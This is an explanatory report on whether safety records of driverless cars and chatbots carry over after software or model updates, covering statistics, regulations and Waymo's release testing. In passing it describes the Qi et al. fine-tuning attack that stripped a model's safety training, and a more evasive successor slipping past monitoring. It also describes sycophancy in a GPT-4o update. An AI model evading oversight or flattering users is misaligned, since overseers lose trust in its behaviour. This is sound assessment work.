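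So a large change in how a car detects obstacles needn't change when it warns the driver. But warning of a stationary obstacle ahead is a narrow task, and 148 tests are too few to reveal a rare failure. Even if the warning worked in every test, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2 percent on the chance that it fails, and that bound is for all the versions combined. Driving through a city involves many more tasks, and an update could improve some while making others worse.

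### The developers' case for continuity

A new release normally keeps much of the old one's code and training data, and the same engineers often build and test it. Many updates also fix a fault that showed up in the fleet's driving. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a human driver who passes a stopped school bus may not learn from it, but a properly validated update can correct a whole fleet. A bad update can spread just as widely, and Koopman and Widen warn that one could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

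Salako and colleagues examine which changes justify a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the only change is the repair of a known defect, the new version is probably at least as reliable, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. The remaining doubt is whether the repair introduced a new fault. An assessor would estimate the chance of this from how often repairs to similarly complex systems, with similar approval procedures, have made them less reliable.

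The case is stronger if B is A with an independent safety monitor added. Suppose the monitor can trigger a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor, but can't prevent A from doing so. It may then rescue some situations in which A would have failed, and it shouldn't create any new ones. Write U_A and U_B for the sets of situations in which A and B fail dangerously, and P(D) for the probability of meeting situation D. Because every member of U_B is also in U_A,

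failure probability of B = Σ P(D) over U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over U_A = failure probability of A

The inequality holds even if nobody knows which situations are in either set. Salako and colleagues still allow for a little doubt, because adding a safety device can, in unlikely cases, make a system less safe.

A typical robotaxi update keeps the monitor and changes the driving software. Zhao and colleagues warned that the new software may get into dangerous situations that the monitor doesn't catch. U_B may then contain situations that were never in U_A, so the inequality no longer follows. A car also has no action that is safe everywhere, since stopping suddenly on a freeway can cause a crash.

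An assessor should also check that a "repair" did more than make the car pass a particular test. Engineers who keep correcting a program until it passes a set of tests remove the bugs those tests can find, but others that differ only slightly may remain. Koopman and colleagues describe this problem, which software testers call the pesticide paradox, and therefore recommend checking a repair with new test data.

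### What a stable average shows

Waymo can also point to a crash rate that has stayed low through many updates. On June 24, 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million miles driven through March. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The company said the "consistency of safety performance" stood out. Since its previous analysis, it had unified its service area in the San Francisco Bay Area, expanded airport service and gathered enough miles in Atlanta for a statistically significant result there.

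Waymo's statement is about changes in where and how the cars drive, and it doesn't mention software versions. The evidence about places is fairly strong. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, the cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said that consistency across locations helped support the conclusions. Serious-injury crashes are too rare for the Atlanta data to add much. Waymo's cars had none there, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but drivers with exactly the human rate would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

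A developer could make a similar argument about software because the same miles cover many releases, but a recent release has little effect on a cumulative average. In the earlier example, a release with ten times the usual crash rate barely changed Waymo's average.

The average also gives little weight to a bad release that the company quickly withdraws. Suppose a developer issues 20 releases. Nineteen of them drive 10 million miles each, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. The other has 6 per million, and the developer withdraws it after one million miles. The whole record shows 120 crashes in 191 million miles, or 0.63 per million. Counting each release equally gives an average of 0.87. If the next release is like a random draw from the same process, 0.87 is the better forecast of its crash rate, and the release has a one in twenty chance of being as bad as the withdrawn one, at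 6 per million. That is well above the 3.77 per million for human drivers in Waymo's areas.

Quick withdrawal still helps, since it limited the bad release in this example to six crashes. A low overall rate is therefore good evidence that the developer's process, including its ability to withdraw a bad update, has kept total harm down, but much weaker evidence that any particular release was safe. Strigini drew the same distinction for aircraft in a message Chambers quotes. The US aviation regulator can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will be a rare exception.

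Counting releases instead of miles shows how much confidence a good process can provide. If n independent releases have all been acceptable, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n on the chance that the next is bad. Tesla released 93 updates in about four years. If a developer released updates at that rate and all 93 were acceptable, the upper bound would be about 3 percent, which would still allow roughly one bad update every 16 months. The developer would also have to check each release separately to know that all 93 were acceptable, because the overall crash rate can't show this.

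The development process changes too. When a company hires new engineers, adopts a new simulator or starts issuing updates more often, its earlier releases become a less reliable guide to later ones. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a review of research on frequent software updates for automated driving, finds that developers still have to solve several problems before they can make such updates safely.

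An average also covers only the kinds of events being counted. Koopman lists blocking a fire truck or passing a school bus as a safety incident even when nobody gets hurt, but an injury-crash rate leaves out such cases. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether its system is ready.

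### The case for a discount

Salako and colleagues call the identical-system rule "Draconian". They accept that, after a change, the old record is no longer a sample of the behaviour an assessor wants to predict, but they argue that it is still relevant because small changes only rarely make a system much less reliable. The rule discards this evidence, which is a particular problem when the safety target is so strict that a developer never has enough evidence anyway. They write that "what is hard is quantifying the effect of this reduced relevance".

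Their solution is to have the assessor state a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old. How much the record counts then depends on φ and on the assessor's other beliefs about the two versions. The assessor has to calculate this effect and can't simply count 90 percent of the miles when φ is 90 percent. Salako and colleagues find that similar-sounding beliefs can support very different conclusions.

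The source of φ matters as well as its size. Suppose the developer built the new version with a better process than the old one. Better processes usually produce better software, but the new version could still be worse if it is an unusually poor product of the better process, or if the old version was an unusually good product of the weaker one. A long safe record makes it more likely that the old version was unusually good, which can weaken the no-worse claim.

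Suppose half of a company's releases have one crash per million miles and the other half have three, in no particular order. Before anyone drives two successive releases, the chance that the newer one is worse is one in four, so φ is 75 percent. If a long record then shows that the older release has the lower crash rate, the chance that the newer one is worse rises to one in two, and φ falls to 50 percent. An assessor who kept φ at 75 percent after seeing the record would be too confident in the newer release.

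A repair can avoid this problem. If engineers remove a defect and change nothing else, the new version should be no worse than the old one, whether the old one was good or bad, and a long safe record doesn't weaken that claim. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a developer's argument is about this particular change or about its releases in general. An argument that the developer fixed the fault and analysed what else the fix could affect links the new version directly to the old one, whereas a claim that its releases are usually good applies to both versions without tying the new one's failure rate to the old one's.

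Before estimating φ, an assessor can check whether full carry-over would be enough to support the safety claim. In the mailing-list discussion, Strigini (2025) agreed with Koopman that the assumption of an unchanging system is "normally wrong", but still found the calculation useful as a best case. For example, a company with 50 million miles and no deaths has an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles even if every mile counts. That record is too short to show that its cars match human drivers, however many of the miles carry over. Strigini added that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. For an updated system, part of that earlier confidence has to come from evidence about the change.

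### Which arguments apply to chatbots

The critics' arguments apply almost unchanged to chatbots. A chatbot's answers on every subject come largely from one network, so more training can change any of them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o kept the product's name and, presumably, most of the underlying model, yet users noticed that the chatbot responded to them differently in many kinds of conversation.

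The strength of the case for continuity depends on what the developer changed. If the developer keeps the same model snapshot and adds a filter that can only block answers, the change resembles the added safety monitor. The filter can't write a new harmful answer, though it may block an answer that a user urgently needs. Editing the standing instructions also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can affect every conversation. Further training changes the weights, which makes the old record less relevant.

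A model trained from scratch may share little with its predecessor except the company, some data and the general training method. The old conversations are then mainly evidence about how well the company builds and checks its models, and that evidence is weak because there are few models to count. If GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had all been acceptable, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini would still give a one in five chance that OpenAI's next model would be unacceptable. Developers also change their training methods between models, so those three may not be repeated trials of the same process.

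New abilities can make an old record misleading. A chatbot may have never given usable instructions for making a weapon only because it didn't know how. A more knowledgeable successor could give them even if it refused such requests just as often. A robotaxi update that allows freeway driving for the first time raises a similar problem, because the old record contains no freeway miles. But the company can easily separate freeway miles from the rest and keep the old record for city streets. A chatbot's new knowledge may affect conversations on any subject, so it is harder to tell which parts of its old record still apply.

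An assessor may choose different presumptions for different kinds of failure. For a retrained chatbot, the assessor might discount the record of giving correct drug doses, but start from zero on the record of refusing dangerous requests if the training changed how the chatbot handles refusals. The table gives a starting point for common cases, before any testing of the new version.

| Presumption | Conditions that favour it | Driving example | Chatbot example |
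|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | A new design or new abilities, or no clear account of what changed | First release that can use freeways, for its freeway driving | New model trained from scratch |
| Discount | Much of the system stays the same, and evidence exists on how similar changes turned out | Retrained driving software with the same sensors and monitor | Further training of an existing model |
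| Carry-over | The same use, and an analysis showing that the change can't increase the failure in question | New passenger display with no connection to the driving software | Same snapshot with an added filter that can only block answers, for harmful answers |

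## Classify the change under the rules that apply

Regulators and developers have their own lists of changes that require new evidence. An assessor needs to know which list applies, because it largely determines what the developer has to produce after an update. But if a change falls outside the listed categories, the developer can comply with every rule and still have no new evidence about the failure that worries the assessor. Most of these rules are far looser than IEC 61508's requirement that the system be identical.

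### California's permit covers where and how the cars drive

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads. It adopted new regulations in 2026. Some provisions took effect at once and others will follow in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The deployment rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, list seven changes for which a company needs an amended permit before it puts the changed cars into service:

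- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles an hour above the one on the permit
- different days or hours of operation
- a new make or model of vehicle
- the removal of a restriction on driving conditions, such as bad weather

A new software release isn't on the list of changes that require an amended permit, so a company could retrain its whole driving system without one, provided the cars stayed within the limits of the existing permit. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall concerned how the cars behaved on streets they already served, so a release that changed such behavior probably wouldn't need an amended permit either.

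For a listed change, the company must describe an updated safety case and support it with data from road tests or simulation. It must also drive at least 25,000 test miles across its operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which it designed the system. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy commercial ones. A first application for an ordinary car requires 50,000 test miles, so an established company gets some credit for having passed before.

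The 25,000 miles can reveal a frequent fault but provide little evidence about crash rates. If the cars drove all of them without an injury crash, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 120 injury crashes per million miles, about 32 times the rate for human drivers where Waymo operates. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in little more than an hour. The 25,000-mile rule also doesn't require a single software version to drive all the miles, so a company that updates its cars during the tests may submit a record that combines different versions. Most of the evidence about rare crashes therefore has to come from the safety case.

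The DMV decides whether the changed system poses an unreasonable risk, and it may consult outside experts. It asks for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, rather than all the evidence itself. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full material may be very technical and long. It also says a company must refine its safety case throughout the system's life. For an ordinary software release, then, the state relies mainly on the company's own review, regular data reports and its power to ask questions after an incident.

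A company also has to send the DMV written notice within ten business days of a change to its contact details or its remote assistants and drivers. It doesn't have to send a similar notice for a routine change to the driving software. A release that adds a new ability is riskier for the company, because the DMV may suspend a permit immediately if the cars have autonomous functions that the application didn't disclose. The DMV may also suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving system, or impose narrower restrictions on areas, types of road, hours or fleet size.

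The rules require companies to certify that they will update their driving systems when safety or a change in traffic law makes it necessary, and that they have procedures for keeping maps current. If a customer owns or leases the car, the company must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has those updates, even if the customer would rather keep the older version because of its long record.

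### Regulation 156 and the maker's own assessment

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker sells it. UN Regulation 156 applies this system to software updates. Under the original text (UN, 2021), any change to configuration parameters is an update, including the single-parameter edit that Chambers would treat as erasing a record. Most such edits, however, need only an assessment by the maker.

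Each maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has adequate procedures for managing updates. Those procedures must let the maker identify which other systems depend on the updated one. They must also let it establish whether an update affects an approved system, adds or enables a function that was absent at approval, or affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation. The maker also has to determine whether existing test "results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", which is the carry-over question applied to formal tests instead of miles.

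If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or its approval documents, the maker must notify the authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further report from a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests. But the maker assesses the update first, so an authority may never examine an update the maker judged irrelevant to the approval. The maker must still record every update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed the maker's checks, and authorities can ask to see these records.

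The regulation also provides for software identification numbers. In the original text, a maker has to change the number only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two releases can therefore share a number if the maker decides that their differences don't affect the approval. An analyst who sorted crashes by these numbers might run into the same problem as with Waymo's broad version labels. Authorities are better placed, because the maker must keep a register of the exact software versions for each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

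A UN notice (2026) made an amended version of the regulation binding from June 4, 2026. According to *UN R156*, an entry on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, a maker that updates cars already on the road now needs an identification number for each type approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed guidance document that aims to make assessments more uniform, but makers and authorities wouldn't have to follow it.

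### Rules written for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, is a type-approval regulation that covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In countries that apply both Regulation 185 and Regulation 156, an automated car that accepts updates will need to satisfy both.

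The other is a global technical regulation, intended partly for countries such as the United States that don't use UN type approval. It binds companies only once a country writes it into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal would require makers to run a safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. They would also have to monitor the cars after deployment and report the results. For an assessor, the monitoring is the most useful addition because it can supply evidence about a version that the original tests never covered, provided the maker reports its results by version.

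Koopman's voluntary standard, UL 4600, is based on the safety argument rather than a list of changes. After a change, the developer has to review the argument and repair any part that no longer holds. Suppose the argument relies on tests in which the cars stopped for school buses, and an update alters how they detect flashing lights. The developer has to decide whether the old tests still support the argument, even though the cars drive on the same streets at the same speeds. This would catch many changes that California's list leaves out, but only if the developer recognises that they affect the argument. An independent assessor checks the work, and no regulator has to approve it unless national law requires it.

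China gives the government more control over updates. A maker must file an over-the-air update with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before sending it to cars, and if the update changes approved technical parameters, the vehicle's approval must be amended. The ministry must approve updates to automated driving functions that don't need a driver's constant supervision. Regulators tightened the system in February 2025 and told makers not to use updates to conceal defects. A retrained driving system would probably need approval in China even if the same release needed no amended permit in California.

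### The EU's test for a "similarly safe" model

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Before a model goes on the EU market, the code requires a full assessment of its systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

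A developer can leave out part of this work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is normally an earlier model that went through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about its design and behaviour to make the comparison. For each systemic risk, the developer has to establish that:

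- it has no reason to expect materially different ways for the harm to come about
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk

This is close to a legal version of the no-worse claim, although it concerns the risk of large-scale harm rather than a measured failure rate. Unusually, a lower score helps the new model meet the benchmark condition, because a model that knows less about viruses, for example, is less useful to someone trying to make one. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could well meet the condition, while a more capable flagship model will often fail it for at least some risks.

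The benchmark scores show much less about what a model will agree to do. Two models may be equally able to explain how to make a poison, but one may refuse and the other may not. The condition on known differences covers such tendencies, but a developer that hasn't tested for a change in refusals may not know about it. An assessor should therefore ask which behavioural tests the developer ran besides the benchmarks.

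The length of the reference model's deployment record isn't one of the conditions. A billion conversations without a known disaster may support the claim that the reference model was acceptable, but they can't make up for a higher benchmark score or a weaker safeguard in the successor. The choice of reference matters more. If a developer compared each of ten successive models only with its predecessor, negligible differences could add up to a large one.

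The developer makes the judgement and reports it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If, after release, further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market.

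### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 use computing power to decide when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties under the Act. The indicative test is

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_orig is the amount of computation that went into training the original model and C_mod is the amount that went into modifying it. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out C_orig for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model carries such risk.

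The test applies to companies that modify another developer's model. When the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines generally treat the result as a later stage of the same model. Several versions with different weights and failure rates can therefore count legally as one model, just as they can share one product name. The developer must still update the safety report, but an assessor can't infer from the legal classification that two versions behave alike.

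### Triggers in the developers' own policies

The large developers also have policies on when to test for dangerous abilities, and the early ones set numerical thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations each time effective compute doubled during training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in how well developers use it. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in risk-relevant areas, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

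Anthropic measured the increase in effective compute from the last fully assessed model, so several small increases could together trigger a new assessment. If each release used 1.5 times as much as the one before, the third would reach 3.4 times the assessed model's level and stay below the threshold. The fourth would reach 5.1 times that level and trigger an assessment.

These policies have since moved from fixed multiples towards judgements about capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from February 2026, relies on periodic risk reports. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers changes in how people can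 use a model, if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment for the first outside release of a frontier model, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Judging a model's ability can catch improvements that come from better training methods without much extra computation. But a developer can't know that a gain is "unexpectedly large" until it has tested for one, so the policy works only if every update gets at least some quick tests. Most of the triggers also depend on greater ability, so they may miss an update that leaves a model's knowledge unchanged but makes it more willing to help with a dangerous request. In each case the company itself decides whether the trigger applies, sometimes with advice from an internal safety group.

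### How system cards use a predecessor's record

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some cards openly rely on work done on an earlier model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the model wasn't notably more capable than Opus 4, so its policy at the time didn't require a full assessment. Anthropic ran some tests anyway and kept the same level of protection. The tests provided new evidence about Opus 4.1, but much of the case for the safeguards came from work on Opus 4.

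OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.1. Its addendum to the GPT-5 card gave updated results on its basic safety tests and referred readers to the earlier card for the safeguards. This is a sensible use of old evidence if the safeguards haven't changed, since a description of a filter can remain accurate when the model behind it changes. But the filter's success rate may not hold, because a new model may phrase a harmful answer in a way the filter misses.

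In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, as "very low". In its September card for Opus 5.5, it rated the risk higher, as "low". Someone who approved Opus 5 for a task based on the July rating would need to reassess that decision before switching to Opus 5.5.

The change in wording doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 has worse tendencies. A more capable model can do more damage with the same tendencies, and a developer may raise its estimate because it has found a gap in its tests. The explanation matters to an assessor because worse behaviour directly weakens the no-worse claim, while a newly discovered gap in the tests also casts doubt on the old "very low" estimate.

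A reader can separate new evidence from inherited evidence in the two cards by checking which model's weights produced each result. Tests of Opus 5.5's weights are new evidence, even if Anthropic designed the tests for an earlier model. Anything users or Anthropic's staff observed while working with Opus 5 is inherited, and the public had used that model for only about two months. Evidence about the company's monitoring and security is harder to classify. The controls may be identical, but their good record with Opus 5 depends partly on how Opus 5 behaved. A successor that is better at avoiding detection could get past the same controls.

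### Five changes sorted by the rules

The table applies these rules to five common changes. For chatbots, it combines the EU code with the developers' policies.

| Change | Driving in California | Driving under UN Regulation 156 | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or prompt edit | No amended permit, unless the new map adds an area or type of road | Maker assesses and records the edit | Usually no full assessment, unless the prompt materially changes what the model does |
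| Bug fix | No amended permit, but the DMV gets a copy of any federal defect report | Maker assesses the fix and notifies the authority if performance or documents change | Usually no full assessment |
| Retrained component | No amended permit if the service stays within its old limits | Maker checks whether old test results still cover the vehicle, and the authority may require more | Developer checks for new abilities and updates its EU report if the old justification no longer holds |
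| New base model | No amended permit for the software alone, but undisclosed functions can lead to suspension | Maker would probably have to notify the authority, which may require new tests | Full assessment before release, with less work if the model is "similarly safe" |
| New sensors or hardware | Amended permit if the vehicle is a new make or model, or the service changes in another listed way | Maker assesses the accompanying software, while other UN regulations cover the hardware | New chips alone don't normally trigger an assessment, but new tools or inputs may |

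The seven changes in California's rules don't include fitting different sensors to the same model of car. This is surprising, because a California DMV (2026) draft of the related testing rules defines an automated driving system as hardware and software together. A company that changed the sensors would still have to keep its safety case up to date, and it could need an amended permit if the new sensors let the cars drive in conditions that the old permit excluded.

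The table also shows why an assessor can't assume that a safety record carries over in full just because a change needs no new permit. A retrained driving system and a corrected street name may both need no amended permit in California, but the earlier record should be discounted much more after the retraining.

### Small changes below a threshold

Some changes that stay within a rule's threshold still have large effects. Under California's speed rule, a company could raise its cars' top speed from 35 to 50 miles an hour without needing an amended permit on that ground, because the increase does not exceed 15. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at the new top speed would involve about twice as much energy as one at the old top speed. The old safety record would include no miles driven at the new top speed.

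The EU's one-third test can also miss small changes that have large effects. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. This took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. A company that modified a model this way would stay far below the threshold, but much of the model's old record on harmful requests would become irrelevant. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users may be another example.

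A model's answers can change even if its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude received poor or garbled responses because of faults in the company's servers, including a misconfiguration on one type of chip. Such faults would not count toward a threshold based on training computation.

Regulators have a practical reason to use thresholds anyway. California gives the DMV 30 business days, or about six weeks, just to tell a company whether its application is complete. If every release needed a permit, a company that updated its cars every 16 days, as Tesla does on average, would have two more releases ready before it heard whether its first application was complete. The delay would also hold back repairs, leaving cars on the road with known faults.

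An assessor's time is better spent asking for the developer's own record of what an update could affect. Regulation 156 requires makers to keep one for every update, including those that no authority reviews. The record shows which parts of the old safety case need new tests. If an update changed the software for recognising school buses, the assessor can ask for school-bus tests even if the rules class the update as minor.

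## Test a new driving release against the old one

The school-bus tests that an assessor requests would normally be part of a much larger set that the developer runs before putting a release on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo tested its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's wider approval process. Waymo's simulator and scenarios have presumably changed a lot since 2022, but the 2025 guidelines still include collision avoidance tests.

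### Freeze the candidate and choose the scenarios

Engineers first settle on the exact version they want to release. At Waymo, a candidate is a specific combination of software, hardware, vehicle and use, such as ride-hailing. If the engineers correct a bug halfway through the tests, they create a new version and have to justify applying the earlier results to it. Waymo allowed several weeks for the collision tests in 2022. A company that releases software twice a week, as Cruise once did, would struggle to test every release for that long.

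The candidate release then drives through a library of simulated scenarios. Waymo's library had more than 13,000 for San Francisco and Phoenix. In each one, another road user does something surprising that forces the car to brake or swerve. Many came from the company's older service in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo added others for denser streets, where its cars met eight or nine times as many pedestrians. In one scenario, a pedestrian jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Staff acted out many scenarios on a closed track while a car's sensors recorded them, using mannequins for the most dangerous roles. Engineers could then change the recorded speeds or positions to make a collision more likely.

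Waymo also replays logs of past driving with the new release in control. This covers far more miles than test cars could drive, and it can reveal situations that the old release handled correctly and the new one doesn't. But the other road users in a log can't react to the new release. Suppose the old release slowed down to let a cyclist go first. If the new release keeps its speed, a real cyclist might brake, but the recorded one rides on. The replay may then show a collision that would not have happened. In other cases, it may miss one that would have. A developer can substitute a simulated cyclist who reacts, but the result then depends on how well the simulation predicts what cyclists do.

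### Compare it with a reference driver and the old release

In the collision tests, Waymo compares the candidate with a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a demanding standard, since every human driver sometimes looks away from the road. Engineers fitted the model's reaction times to data from human drivers. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

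Kusano and colleagues divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the candidate had to have no more collisions than the reference driver in each group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It also had to meet both standards for vehicles as a whole, and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole.

A candidate can therefore pass while doing worse than the release it will replace. In one group of scenarios, in which pedestrians crossed in front of the car, the candidate had more simulated collisions than the previous release but still met the standard. Engineers found that it braked early and hard where the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Relative to the reference driver, the change amounted to only one more collision, and Waymo did no further tests.

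The decision was reasonable, because passing close to a pedestrian leaves little room for error. But a car that brakes harder may get hit from behind, and the collision tests left out crashes with road users who weren't part of the original conflict. An assessor would want to know whether another of Waymo's tests covered that risk.

Small differences between releases can also come from the simulator. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, a group's collision score varied by up to about 1.5 percent of the number of scenarios in the group. For an average group of about 370 scenarios, that is up to five or six collisions.

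A better score doesn't necessarily mean a lower crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Suppose a candidate avoids ten of the old release's collisions but has two new ones, so its score improves by eight. If each of the ten situations arises once in 100 million miles and each of the two once in a million, the new release will have 1.9 more collisions per million miles. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the tests to estimate an overall crash rate. To use them for the no-worse claim, an assessor needs a list of the scenarios in which the outcome changed and an estimate of how common each is.

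### Check the simulator, then drive with staff on board

Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a test track, using the candidate software and soft mannequins. The simulator had to predict at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. The simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, so that the simulator didn't overstate the braking performance. These checks cover about half a percent of the library. They leave out conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52 percent of the scenarios, because staff can't safely let two cars collide.

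Trained staff then drive the cars on public roads and take over when necessary. Engineers simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launches, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had caused the conflict. The library had no suitable scenario for 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't included. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps.

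Even a library of 13,000 scenarios had missed a quarter of these events, and Waymo learned this only by driving. A routine update on familiar streets would probably reveal fewer gaps than a launch in a new area.

### Who approves a release

Waymo's 2025 guidelines list twelve criteria for approval. One compares the candidate release's predicted crash rate with those of human drivers and earlier releases. Another concerns traffic rules and can include the share of encounters in which the car obeys them. According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo applies the same analysis to "safety-relevant software updates" as to a launch in a new area. Waymo decides which updates count as safety-relevant, so an assessor should ask how it classified the release.

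The company also uses its old record at this stage. Favarò and colleagues combine tests of the candidate with data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". The weight they give each can depend on how much the system has changed. In practice this discounts the older data, but the guidelines don't give a formula for the discount.

The specialists responsible for each test report the results to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits on its mileage or operating conditions, or introduce it gradually. It weighs all twelve criteria together, and a single result usually doesn't decide the matter, although individual events have blocked releases. Everyone involved works for Waymo, including the people who check the process independently of the testers.

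Waymo's guidelines don't include its pass marks. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a good reason not to propose a common standard yet, but Waymo could still publish its own marks. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely.

### Nine companies and no common threshold

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found no universal threshold for approving a release among other developers either. It draws on interviews with nine people involved in developing or testing automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees decided when they had tested enough by combining safety requirements, measured performance, benchmarks and engineering judgement. Two said that time and resources also affect how much testing they do.

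The study had only nine interviewees. Seven came through the researchers' own contacts, and none was based in the United States. The researchers relied on what the interviewees told them and didn't inspect the companies' tests. The study is good evidence that practices vary, but it can't show how common each practice is.

Song and colleagues say little directly about regression tests in their interview study. The tests appear in a framework the researchers built from the interviews, in which failures on the road become test scenarios for later releases. Regression tests aren't among the study's seven main findings, and the researchers haven't yet evaluated the framework in a complete industrial project.

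Two practical problems from the interviews affect regression tests. The first is that some serious failures occur only occasionally, even when testers repeat the same conditions. If a fault appears in one run out of 20, a release that still has it has a 60 percent chance of passing ten runs. Testers would need about 60 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below one in 20. The second is that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer, so developers have to repeat at least some tests on the form of the software that the cars will run.

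One interviewee expected companies to rely less on "proven in use" arguments as scenario testing improves. That may be right for common situations, but scenario tests can't replace a driving record for situations that nobody thought to include.

### What a pass establishes

Let w_i be the number of times a car meets situation i in a million miles, and p_i the chance that it fails each time. The failure rate per million miles is then

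failure rate = Σ w_i × p_i

The sum covers every situation on the road, but a regression test provides evidence about p_i only for situations in the library. An assessor has to get the weights w_i from another source. If the new release does at least as well in every kind of situation tested, the result supports the no-worse claim only for the tested part of the sum.

The made-up example below has three situations, two of them in the library. The new release passes every old scenario, and on the road it has half as many failures as the old release in both of the tested situations:

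| Situation | In the library | Encounters per million miles | Old release, failures per million miles | New release, failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Yes | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Yes | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unusual roadworks | No | 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The chance of failure at unusual roadworks has risen from 0.5 percent to 2 percent, which alone raises the total failure rate by 38 percent. Driving with staff on board probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because in 50,000 miles the cars would meet such roadworks about once and have a 98 percent chance of getting through safely.

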